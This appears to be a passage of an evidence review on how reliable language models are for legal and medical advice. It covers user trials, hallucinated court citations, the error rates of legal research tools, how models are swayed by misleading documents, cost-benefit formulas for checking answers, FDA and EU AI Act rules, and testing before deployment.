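### What a fall on Moral Scenarios can mean

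Moral Scenarios, the MMLU subject with paired stories, has an answer key because its developers kept only stories on which people agreed. Moral judgments should be most stable in such cases. Oh and Demberg found that models were highly accurate across different prompts when no values were in conflict, and the word and position effects that Huang reported weakened when a model had a clear view. If accuracy on such questions falls by 19.8 points, as in the March 2026 audit, other explanations are worth considering before a change in the model's moral views.

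The format is a more likely cause, because the model has to get both stories right and then choose the matching letter. If errors on the two stories are independent, the audit's fall in ethics accuracy from 61.5% to 41.7% corresponds to a fall of 14 points on single stories, from about 78% to 65%. Some of that fall could still come from rewriting that changed the stories' meaning.

Testers could separate these causes by presenting each story alone and asking for a judgment in plain words, before and after the rewording. If the judgments stay the same while the answer letters change, the problem is how the model handles the format. If the judgments change, testers would also need people to judge both versions. There is good evidence of unstable moral judgment only if people's answers stay the same and the model's answers change more than they do when the same wording is repeated.

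Moral Scenarios tests a narrow skill. An ethics adviser has to notice which facts are missing, explain the reasons on each side and recognize when a case differs from the familiar one. Moral Scenarios tests none of these abilities, so a high score is little evidence that a model has them, and a fall is little evidence that it lacks them.

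## Trials with users and records from practice

The experiments described so far scored what a model wrote. Whether a patient or client benefits also depends on which facts they gave the model, which parts of the reply they believed and what they did next. Trials with users measure the combined effect. Participants write their own messages, so the result includes any harm from clumsy wording but doesn't separate it from the effects of other problems.

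### The Oxford trial of health advice to the public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Nature Medicine, February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether chatbots help ordinary people decide what to do about symptoms. The trial had 1,298 adult participants in the UK, who each worked through up to two of ten scenarios as if the symptoms were their own. They chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right level of care. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions worth considering.

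The team assigned participants at random to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a model that searches the internet before replying) or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or went directly to a trusted site, usually the National Health Service website. Each group gave 600 answers. The team also gave the full scenarios to the models with no participant involved.

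| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

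Participants who used a chatbot chose the right level of care about as often as the control group. With 600 answers per group, the margin of error for the difference is about 5.6 percentage points either way, so the trial could have missed a small benefit or harm. Chatbot users named a relevant condition about a third of the time. The odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high in the control group, which implies a success rate of about 45%. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

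The trial compared chatbots with internet search rather than with no help. The participants were healthy people paid £2.25 to play a role, and the models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether real users would benefit.

#### Where the right answers were lost

The fall from 95% to about a third overstates how poorly the participants did. An answer got full credit if it named at least one condition on the doctors' list, with no penalty for wrong guesses. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model that lists several has more chances to be right. The question about the level of care gives a fairer comparison because everyone had to choose exactly one level. On that question, the models alone averaged 56.3%, at least 12 points more than the people using them.

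The table still shows where the losses occurred. On average, the share of cases with a relevant condition fell by 26 points between the model working alone and the model in conversation, and by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's final answer. More than half of the loss therefore occurred after the model had mentioned a relevant condition.

Missing facts explain much of the first loss. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the participant never added any more symptoms. In a conversation about gallstones, the participant left out where the pain was, how bad it was and how often it came. The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, the model first made correct suggestions, then added wrong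 ones as the participant gave more details. In two others, the model focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". One reply recommended calling both an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

In the second loss, users had received a mixture of good and bad suggestions and couldn't tell which was which, so it would be unfair to say they ignored good advice. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions that participants put in their final answers, 38.7% were on the list, only slightly better than picking from the model's suggestions at random. Two participants seem to have judged the advice as they would a person's, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

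#### Two descriptions of the same headache

In the trial's best-known example, from a scenario about bleeding around the brain, two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised one to lie down in a dark room and correctly advised the other to seek emergency care. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* lists such cases as a separate type of problem, in which slight variations in a question produce very different answers.

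But the messages differed in more than wording. Only the second participant, who got the better answer, mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, which is one of the main signs of this kind of bleeding. A doctor might therefore also have reacted more strongly to the second message. The first reply was still inadequate, because a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can mean meningitis and is urgent however it began. GPT-4o's reply should at least have included a question about the onset.

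The trial doesn't show how many errors came from wording alone. Nobody sent the model the same message repeatedly to see how often its advice varied, or reworded a message while keeping its facts. The conversations are public, so other researchers could do both. For example, they could resend the first participant's message 50 times, then add the word "suddenly" and compare the advice.

#### MedQA scores and simulated patients

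Bean and colleagues also checked whether the models' scores on medical exam questions would have predicted these results. They selected 236 MedQA questions that mentioned the conditions in the scenarios. The models usually scored above 60%, the approximate pass mark for people, but in several cases they scored above 80% while participants' success rate was below 20%. Across the scenarios, the models' scores were largely unrelated to participants' success rates.

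Some of that mismatch is unsurprising. There were only six MedQA questions about tinnitus and ten about bleeding around the brain, so those scores are imprecise. A question that mentions gallstones may be about treatment rather than whether to see a doctor. The comparison is also between scenarios and includes only three models, so it can't show whether choosing a model with a higher MedQA score would help users.

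The team didn't test reworded MedQA questions either, so there is no direct evidence on whether those questions would have predicted the results better. A large improvement seems unlikely, because a paraphrased exam question still contains every finding and no user has to pick the right suggestion out of the reply.

Simulated patients were also a poor substitute for real ones. GPT-4o played the patient in 300 conversations and then answered the same two questions as the participants. It chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both far more often than the participants did. Its answers also varied much too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did. Scenarios that were easier for simulated patients were only slightly easier for real participants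 when choosing a level of care, and no easier when naming conditions.

The simulated clients in the *LexPilot* test may be unrealistic in similar ways, so models might regain even less of the accuracy they lose from missing facts when they question real clients.

### Diagnosis before all the facts are in

A patient's first message usually arrives before any examination or test. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (JAMA Network Open, April 2026), Rao, Esmail and colleagues examined how 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, perform at different stages of a case. They presented 29 published teaching cases one step at a time, asking for a differential diagnosis (a list of conditions that could explain the symptoms), then for suitable tests, a final diagnosis and treatment.

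According to Mass General Brigham, the hospital system behind the study, every model reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when given all the relevant information. On differential diagnosis, failure rates were often above 80%. Rao and colleagues conclude that the models settle on a single answer too early, whereas doctors keep several possibilities open. They also conclude that the models are not ready to advise patients without supervision.

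The questions behind the 80% failure rate ask for every correct option on a list, and one omission or one extra choice makes the whole answer a failure. A model that judges each of eight options correctly 80% of the time, independently, will get the complete list right only 17% of the time. When partial answers count, accuracy on differential diagnosis is around 75%, according to the commentary at Peter Attia MD. A final diagnosis usually has one right answer, so the scoring makes the gap between early and late stages look wider than it is.

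The study's new summary score also stretches the differences between models. It plots a model's accuracy in five areas on the spokes of a pentagon and measures the area inside. If the accuracies are *a*₁ to *a*₅, in order around the pentagon, the score is

(*a*₁*a*₂ + *a*₂*a*₃ + *a*₃*a*₄ + *a*₄*a*₅ + *a*₅*a*₁) / 5.

A model with 90% accuracy in every area scores 0.81, and one with 80% scores 0.64, so the score is close to the square of average accuracy. The score and raw accuracy rank the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98, although Rao and colleagues present the score's wider spread as revealing differences that raw accuracy does not show.

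The team also tested the models without web search or optional reasoning settings, and no clinicians answered the same questions. So the results don't show how the models compare with clinicians, or how well they would do with the settings people are likely to use for a hard case.

Other evidence from hospitals is more favorable to models. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* compares records that models and physicians wrote for patients with acute poisoning. DeepSeek's model averaged a near-perfect 4.98 for differential diagnosis, while the physicians did better on the current diagnosis. *The 5R's of large language model‐assisted diagnosis*, a guide for hospital doctors, recommends models for differential diagnosis, provided the doctor thinks about the case first. A model can apparently write a useful list of possible diagnoses and still fail to match an examiner's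 list exactly.

Information was incomplete in both the early stages and the Oxford trial. A model may do well on a complete case, however it is worded, and still give poor advice at the point when most patients would ask for it.

### Trials with professionals

Professionals aren't guaranteed to benefit from using AI, even though they should be better than the public at choosing facts and spotting bad suggestions. Bean and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors with a language model did only marginally better on diagnostic problems than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. They cite a similar result for radiologists reading chest X-rays with an AI system.

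Doctors who choose when to use a model describe better experiences. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, an interview study in the United States and the Netherlands, a Dutch doctor recalls a very sick 60-year-old patient whose illness made no sense. With her consent, the doctor asked a model, which suggested a rare disease that turned out to be right. The doctor checked the suggestion in a guidebook, as anyone using such a tool should. But doctors tend to recall memorable successes in interviews, which can't show how often a model wasted a doctor's time or suggested the wrong disease.

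#### Law students with and without AI

The evidence is more favorable in law, where several randomized trials have used law students as stand-ins for junior lawyers. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reported the first of these trials, in which GPT-4 made students much faster but improved their legal analysis only slightly and inconsistently.

Newer tools did better. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026), students completed realistic assignments with no AI, with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, or with Vincent AI, a legal tool that looks up sources before it answers. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025), which covered the study when it first came out, reports that 127 students completed six assignments and that both tools improved the quality of the work in four, by 10% to 28% with o1-preview and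 8% to 15% with Vincent. Students also finished five of the six faster. Neither tool improved the drafting of a confidentiality agreement.

Most of the improvement was in clarity, organization and professionalism, although o1-preview also deepened the legal analysis in three assignments. The evidence on accuracy was mixed, except that o1-preview made students' work more accurate in an assignment about a single document they were given, a legal complaint. So the trial is good evidence that AI helps students produce better legal documents more quickly, but weaker evidence that the law in those documents is right.

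The researchers also counted hallucinations, meaning invented or false material. *Ready for Primetime*, a promotional page from vLex, the company that makes Vincent, reports 11 in the work done with o1-preview, three with Vincent and four without AI. If the students completed every assignment and the three conditions were equally common, each count comes from about 250 assignments. At that scale, the difference between three and four is meaningless, and even the difference between 11 and four could be due to chance. The counts do show that students also made such errors without AI.

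In a later trial at the University of Minnesota, about 100 law students summarized legal sources, applied them to a client's problem and revised a memo. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports that students who used AI for the summaries did 50% to 70% better on them. They also did better at applying the sources, when nobody could use AI, perhaps because they had started with a clearer account of the law. The model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Midwest Frontier AI.

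At the end, everyone revised their memo with AI. Weak drafts often improved, while strong ones sometimes got worse, which the researchers interpret as AI replacing careful thought. This may be right, but grading is never perfectly consistent, so drafts that get high marks partly by luck will tend to get lower marks the second time, whatever the student does in between. A comparison group that revised without AI would have shown how much of the decline was due to AI.

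Models can also compare well with experts at explaining the law. Professors from 14 law schools wrote and answered 40 questions of the kind first-year contracts students ask. In nearly 3,000 blind comparisons, they preferred the AI's answer to a colleague's about 75% of the time, according to ABA Journal's *Artificial intelligence is better tutor than law profs, new study finds*. The questions were probably clearer than those a confused student or a client would ask, though, because professors wrote them.

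None of these trials deliberately varied the wording of a question. But the students in the two AI trials used the tools for whole assignments, and their work improved on average, so any harm from badly worded requests was too small to cancel the benefits. These students had legal training and the materials for each task, so we can't assume the same for people like Ben, who don't know which facts matter.

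### Invented citations in court filings

The most visible record of AI errors in law outside experiments is a public database maintained by Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. By October 10, 2026, it contained 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to an analysis by Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. People representing themselves account for 885 of the US cases and lawyers for 587. Cases involving US lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

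Large firms have also filed documents containing AI errors. On April 9, 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's most prestigious firms, filed an emergency motion in a bankruptcy case. The Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court* reports that the motion contained inaccurate citations and misquoted the US Bankruptcy Code. Opposing lawyers noticed, and the firm apologized to the judge on April 18. The firm's list of about three dozen errors included passages that did not appear in the real cases it cited, according to ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI*. Some of the errors were clerical and unrelated to AI. Mukunda (2026), in *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI's Hype*, notes that the firm had rules for using AI but its staff had not followed them, and that a second review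 also failed.

#### Why the counts are not error rates

These records show that the failures happen even in firms with the money to prevent them, but not how often, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI. If lawyers used AI ten times as much and its error rate halved, the number of bad filings would still rise fivefold. Better detection would also add entries, since judges and opposing lawyers now know to look for fake cases. The database still omits every invented citation that nobody noticed.

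Some entries record only a warning rather than a punishment, and Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 entries involving US lawyers. The entries also provide little evidence about which tools are safest. In about four fifths of the lawyers' entries, the tool is unidentified or the court only implied that someone had used AI. ChatGPT is the tool named most often, but the most popular chatbot would probably appear most often even if it were no worse than the others. Products sold specifically to lawyers appear in roughly 30 to 40 entries.

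The database is also poor evidence about wording. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) finds that invented citations are the most common type of incident and that misrepresented precedents are also frequent. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that ChatGPT made up police testimony. In all of these incidents, the model supplied something false and a person failed to check it. Showing that the wording was at fault would require knowing what the lawyer typed and whether a different version would have produced real sources, which the database doesn't record.

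Lou and Shin think it plausible that people without lawyers get more invented law because they describe their problems in everyday or mistaken terms. The large number of entries from self-represented people is consistent with that, but it could equally be because they use general chatbots more often or have no access to a legal database to check citations.

### Error rates of legal research tools

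Measuring how often a tool hallucinates requires a fixed set of questions. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) used one to test three commercial legal research tools: Lexis+ AI, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. Some makers of these tools had advertised them as free of hallucinations. The tools use retrieval-augmented generation, which means that they search a collection of legal sources and give the model what they find. They still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

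LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) explains that the errors, found in up to a third of the answers, include describing a real case wrongly and citing law that doesn't apply, so not all of these answers cited fake cases. Such errors can be harder to catch than a fake case, because the citation leads to a real document and the lawyer has to read it to find the problem. The legal tools still did substantially better than general models without access to sources.

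The rates are for the tools' answers before anyone checks them, in the versions the researchers tested. The trial by Schwarcz and colleagues found three hallucinations in about 250 assignments, or roughly one in 80. The two results don't contradict each other, because that trial used a different tool and different tasks, and the students could correct the tool's mistakes before handing in their work. Neither study measured how the error rate changes when a lawyer rewords the same question.

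### How supplied documents correct and mislead a model

Retrieval helps only if the model gets the right documents. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, which also compared question formats in law and medicine, Molfetta and colleagues created 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one piece of European Union law affects another, for example by repealing or extending it. Seven models answered from memory, then with the two relevant legal documents, and then with versions altered to mislead them. The altered versions changed details such as dates, exceptions or the relationship between two rules, without stating a wrong answer outright. The instructions allowed the models to disregard documents that seemed misleading.

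The team did the same with MedQA, using background passages generated by a model. The table gives the results for five of the seven models:

| Model | EU law: from memory | Right documents | Altered documents | MedQA: from memory | Right passages | Altered passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% | 86.9% | 89.7% | 18.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% | 84.1% | 86.4% | 54.8% |
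| Mistral-3 14B | 53.4% | 87.3% | 19.5% | 67.6% | 68.8% | 13.0% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% | 67.3% | 68.1% | 18.9% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% | 62.6% | 63.7% | 11.9% |

The right documents raised Gemini's accuracy in law by 27 points. The altered ones lowered it to 14.0%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model was following the false information rather than just getting confused. Altering only a fifth of the passages lowered the accuracy of GPT-OSS 20B, a smaller version of GPT-OSS 120B, to 35.7%, compared with 88.4% with the right documents.

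Molfetta and colleagues conclude that misleading authority sways models more in law than in medicine, and that it sways larger models more. The first conclusion depends heavily on the two GPT-OSS models, which were misled much less by false medical passages than by false legal ones. Compared with answering from memory, false passages lowered the accuracy of the other five models more in medicine than in law. Gemini lost 68 points in medicine and 57 in law. GPT-OSS 120B also weakens the second conclusion, because it was misled least by false medical passages.

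The evidence is stronger that correct documents help more in law than in medicine. Every model gained at least 21 points in law, compared with no more than three on MedQA. Models had more to gain in law because they knew less about how these documents relate to each other. The questions were also drawn from the documents, and the models received the right pair each time. A lawyer's search may return a related but irrelevant case or miss the decisive one, so the 97.5% result is closer to a best case than to a typical one.

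The altered documents are a worst case in the opposite direction, because another model wrote them to deceive. Following them may also not always be a mistake. If a document states that a regulation expired in 2021, a model with no other source has little reason to doubt the date, and the same is true of a junior lawyer who has only that document. The lawyer, however, can look the regulation up elsewhere.

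Honest mistakes can have similar effects. A search tool may return an old version of a statute, or a client may upload a draft contract instead of the signed one. A model that relies on such a document could give the same wrong answer to every paraphrase of the question, so it would look stable in a test that changes only the wording. To find this weakness, a tester would have to change the documents and keep the question the same.

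## How much a fall should change trust in advice

A fall in accuracy matters to users only if it changes what they do. They can check the model's answer, act on it unchecked, or not use the model. The best choice depends on how often the model is wrong, how much harm a mistake would do, and how easily someone could catch it.

### When a check pays

Let *p* be the chance that an answer is wrong, *L* the cost of acting on a wrong answer, and *c* the cost of a check. Someone who skips the check loses *pL* on average. A check that catches every error pays when

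*pL* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* / *L*.

Suppose a check takes half an hour, and the error rate rises from 10% to 17% when clients word the questions themselves. Accuracy then falls by 7 points, the same as the overall fall in the March 2026 audit.

| Cost of an error | Checking pays above | Average loss at 10% | Average loss at 17% | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 2.5% | 2 hours | 3.4 hours | Check in both cases |
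| 4 hours | 12.5% | 24 minutes | 41 minutes | Check only after the fall |
| 1 hour | 50% | 6 minutes | 10 minutes | Don't check in either case |

The fall changes whether users should check an answer only if an error would lose them between about 2.9 and 5 hours. Even a fall of 19.8 points, which would raise the error rate to 29.8%, would only lower the bottom of that range to 1.7 hours. If an error would lose them more than about 5 hours, users should have been checking the answers before the fall.

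Real checks miss some errors, so the fall can affect whether the model is worth using. Suppose the half-hour check catches 70% of errors and each missed error adds 20 hours of work. Checks and missed errors then take an average of 1.1 hours per answer at a 10% error rate and 1.5 hours at 17%. If the model saves 1.3 hours per answer before subtracting this time, it is worth using at the 10% error rate but not at 17%.

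A benchmark score can't be used as *p*, because *p* has to describe the user's own questions, in the user's own words, answered with whatever tools and documents the model will have. The harm from an error also varies, from the nuisance of an out-of-date phone number to a wrong filing deadline that can end a case.

### When the user can't check

Many people lack the knowledge or money to check a model's answer, so they have to compare the model with what they would otherwise do. If all errors are equally harmful, a model whose error rate rises from 10% to 17% when the wording changes is still a better choice than deciding alone for someone who would be wrong 30% of the time. But the same rise makes the model a worse choice than a legal aid website that would be wrong 15% of the time.

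Errors in different directions rarely do equal harm. In the dispute over Anna's house, Ben might give up if he had no advice. A model's incorrect answer that he has no claim would then leave him no worse off, unless he would otherwise have called a lawyer. But if the answer is wrongly that he is sure to win, he could pay court fees and spend months on the case. Ben therefore needs to know how often each error happens, which an overall accuracy figure doesn't show.

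### Applying this to five users

A lawyer can look up a cited case in about five minutes. If an invented case in a court filing takes 40 hours to correct and apologize for, looking up each citation saves time on average whenever the chance of invention exceeds about 0.2%. The legal research tools that Magesh and colleagues tested hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Even if only a small share of those errors were invented cases, the lawyer should look up every citation, however little rewording the question lowers the model's accuracy.

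Legal judgments are harder to check. Finding out whether a text message counts as a signed writing in a particular state might take two hours. If a wrong answer wastes ten hours, the check saves time on average when the error rate is above 20%. A rise in the error rate from 10% to 17% doesn't justify the check, but a rise to 29.8% does. Whether to check these judgments therefore depends on how far accuracy falls, and the audit's margin of error is too wide to settle that.

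**A self-represented litigant** can do some of the same checks. Many court opinions are free online, and a court clerk can often confirm a deadline or a form. The litigant usually can't check whether a claim is strong enough to pursue. For that decision, the model is more useful for preparing for a short appointment at a legal aid clinic, for example by listing the documents and dates a lawyer will ask about. The *LexPilot* results suggest that missing facts are likely to do more damage than clumsy wording. A lawyer may notice what the litigant left out.

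A clinician can compare a suggested drug dose with a guideline in a few minutes, and a wrong dose can be fatal, so checking is worthwhile at almost any error rate. In an emergency, though, checking delays treatment. A doctor who can't check in time has to weigh the model's suggestion against their own judgment, so a fall in the model's accuracy matters directly.

**A patient** often wants to know whether to see a doctor. In a constructed example, 5% of people with a certain symptom are seriously ill. A model reassures 80% of those with a harmless cause, but also 10% of those who are seriously ill. A patient who gets a reassuring answer then has a 0.7% chance of being seriously ill:

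(0.05 × 0.10) / (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.80) ≈ 0.007.

If everyday wording makes the model miss 17% of serious cases instead of 10%, the chance that a patient it reassures is seriously ill rises to 1.1%. Someone who considers a missed illness 100 times as bad as an unnecessary appointment should see a doctor whenever that chance exceeds 1%, so here the fall in accuracy reverses the decision. Patients don't know these numbers, so a reasonable habit is to act on a chatbot's warning but not to let its reassurance override official advice that a symptom is urgent.

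**A hospital ethics committee** can't use the formula in the same way, because its hard cases have no agreed answer and therefore no error rate. A fall on Moral Scenarios gives the committee little reason to change anything. It can still use a model to list considerations, missing facts and similar cases, because the members would examine these anyway. The committee should be more careful with the model's verdicts. If a verdict changes when a nurse tells the story instead of the family, the members should ask which details made the difference. They should also discuss the case before reading the model's view, so that it doesn't set the direction of the meeting.

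### Reasons to give the falls less weight

#### Newer models

The published percentages probably overstate the problem today, because most of the tested models date from 2024 or 2025 and far stronger ones are now in use. In the tests by Faghih and colleagues, larger Qwen models were steadier than smaller ones.

The evidence on more recent models is narrower. Huang found that GPT-5.6 Luna still tended to affirm whatever a moral question proposed, and Claude Opus 5 did much worse in *LexPilot* when decisive facts were missing. Neither result measures how much a current model's accuracy falls when someone rewords a legal or medical question without changing the facts.

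Rewording can also matter more to the decision about checking when the model is better. Suppose a strong model is wrong on 2% of questions in their original wording and 3.4% as clients word them, the same proportional rise as a weaker model's from 10% to 17%. If an error loses the lawyer 20 hours, checking saves time overall when the error rate is above 2.5%. A lawyer who relied on the strong model's original score would wrongly stop checking. With the weaker model, the lawyer would check whichever score they used.

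#### Inconsistent professionals

Lawyers and doctors are inconsistent too. The medical students who read Gourabathina and colleagues' cases, for example, did not always agree with one another. This is a good reason not to demand perfect stability from a model. The fair comparison is between a professional who uses the model and the same professional without it.

A model's errors can be harder to notice. If 50 lawyers each misread a statute occasionally, they will misread it in different ways, and a colleague may catch the mistake. If all 50 ask the same model, they may get the same wrong answer, and a second lawyer who checks it with the model will appear to confirm it. Both groups could make the same number of errors on average, but the worst case is much worse for the group that relies on one model.

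#### Tools that retrieve sources

Tools that search for sources should make fewer errors because of unfamiliar wording, provided the search finds the right documents.

Retrieval also makes answers quicker to check, which is a reason to check more of them. If a link to the right paragraph cuts the check from 30 minutes to five, and a missed error wastes four hours, checking saves time on average when the chance of error is above 2.1%, rather than 12.5%. This only works if the user opens the link and reads the paragraph.

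### Asking the same question in several wordings

Users can check for instability by asking a question several times in different words. This works best if they start a new conversation each time, keep the facts the same, and avoid hinting at the answer they want. Reversing the question also helps, for example by asking whether the insurance covers the damage and then whether the policy excludes it.

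A constructed example shows what they can learn. Out of 100 yes-or-no questions, a model answers 80 correctly in any wording and eight incorrectly in any wording. On the other 12, each wording has an even chance of getting the right answer. A user who asks each question once gets 14 wrong answers on average. A user who asks three times gets this:

| Result of three wordings | Questions | Majority answer wrong | Error rate |
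|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 91 | 9.5 | 10.4% |
| They disagree | 9 | 4.5 | 50% |

If an answer is worth checking when its chance of being wrong is above 12.5%, someone who asked each question once should check every answer, while someone who asked each question in three wordings needs to check only the nine with conflicting answers. If the threshold is 2.5%, the extra wordings save no work, because the unanimous answers also need checking.

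Agreement across versions of a question doesn't prove that an answer is correct. Most of the wrong answers in the example come from the eight questions the model gets wrong every time. This could happen if the model learned a rule that has since changed, or if Ben leaves out Anna's text message in all three versions. Having the model write the paraphrases itself brought only small gains. A second model from another company might not share the error, but it may have learned from the same web pages.

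The user should also decide on the wordings in advance and count all the answers, instead of stopping at the first welcome one.

### What professional rules require

#### Lawyers and courts

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies its model ethics rules to generative AI. The states adapt these rules for their own lawyers, so the opinion is influential but not binding. Under the opinion, lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and can't do, and they have to review its output as closely as the tool and the task require.

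The opinion also suggests that a lawyer's earlier experience with a tool may justify less review. A commentary in the National Law Review calls this inconsistent, because the same opinion describes these tools as "a rapidly moving target". Last week's experience may not predict how an updated model will perform today. The objection is sound, and differences in wording strengthen it, because a lawyer's experience covers only the way that lawyer phrases questions. A recent test of the current version, using questions worded by several people, would be a better reason to review less.

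Court rules apply to the finished document. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing, including a person without a lawyer, certifies that they made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports their legal claims. Some judges also require a statement about the use of AI. The Illinois Supreme Court's policy, in effect since January 2025, does not require disclosure, but it does require users to review AI-generated content before submitting it. Under all of these rules, the signer is responsible for an invented case, however the question to the AI was worded.

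#### Clinical software in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some clinical software as medical devices. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance issued on January 29, explains which software falls outside that category. The software has to meet four conditions:

- It doesn't analyze medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
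- It works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgment.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The fourth condition depends on the professional having time to check, so the FDA does not treat software for urgent decisions as meeting it. People are more likely to over-rely on an automated suggestion when a decision is urgent. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that uses ordinary records to predict a patient's future risk of heart problems for a doctor to consider, but it still oversees such software if the prediction covers the next 24 hours.

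The FDA recommends that developers describe how they validated the software and have its output flag missing or unexpected information. The second recommendation addresses a weakness that models showed in the consultation experiments. The FDA's recommendations for meeting the fourth condition do not include rewording tests.

Software that gives recommendations to patients meets the definition of a device, although the agency chooses not to enforce the rules for some lower-risk products. The definition depends on what a product is for, so it is less clear whether a general chatbot counts as a device if its developer does not market it for medical use.

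The rules for generative AI may change. On August 18, 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper seeking comments on risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports judging a device by how independently it acts and how serious a wrong output would be. These criteria are close to the quantities in the checking formula, where *L* is the seriousness of an error. A device that acts independently leaves less opportunity for a check.

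People disagree about who should do the testing. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, on the grounds that the makers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. Developers do know more about the model, but a hospital can't leave all of the testing to them, because it knows how its own patients describe their symptoms.

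#### The EU AI Act

*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act, reproduced by the European Commission, requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently. Their instructions must state the level of accuracy and how the provider measured it. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those arising from interaction with people. This duty plausibly covers sensitivity to a user's wording, but the article sets no maximum fall in accuracy and specifies no particular test.

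These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because the technical standards were late:

| High-risk systems | Original date | Present date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, including some court tools | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Products covered by Annex I, including some medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

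Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design does not change. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives 2030 as the new deadline for public authorities in general, but the regulation sets that date in its paragraph on systems already in use. Anyone planning a new tool for courts should therefore not count on the extra time.

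Most legal advice falls outside the high-risk category. Annex III, as quoted by Mishcon de Reya, covers systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, and similar uses in alternative dispute resolution. It does not list a law firm's own research tool.

In its examples, the European Commission classes a system that reads the facts of a case and suggests precedents to a judge as high-risk, but not a chatbot on a court's website that explains deadlines and required documents. A self-represented litigant may still depend on that chatbot and describe the problem in unusual terms, so the court has good reason to test it with reworded questions even though Article 15 does not require this.

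### A sound test before deployment

A law firm or hospital can estimate *p* for its own work. The questions should be private, so the model can't have learned the answers. Closed cases are a good source, especially if the organization kept the client's or patient's first message. Staff need to remove identifying details and make sure the provider will not train on the questions. Gourabathina and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4's accuracy was 71% on MedQA but 28% on real hospital records. The tasks differed, so the gap was not due to wording alone, but it shows how poorly an exam score can predict performance on an organization's own cases.

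#### Writing and checking the versions

Each question needs about five rewordings, which was enough to reveal most of the unstable questions in the experiment by Thakur and colleagues. The set could include a colleague's short version, a client's long one, and one that hints at the desired answer. As in a replication of the audit, two experts should check every version without seeing the answer key. Testers should also repeat the original wording as a baseline.

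Other versions should change a decisive fact, such as by adding Anna's signed letter to the house dispute. Testers need to score these separately and require the correct new answer. Other questions should leave out a decisive fact, and the model should get credit for asking about it or explaining why it matters.

The test has to use the same settings, documents and instructions as the planned deployment. Even formatting can matter. Faghih and colleagues cite a study in which trivial changes to the prompt format moved accuracy by up to 76 points. A model update is a reason to run the test again.

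#### Comparing each question with its own rewording

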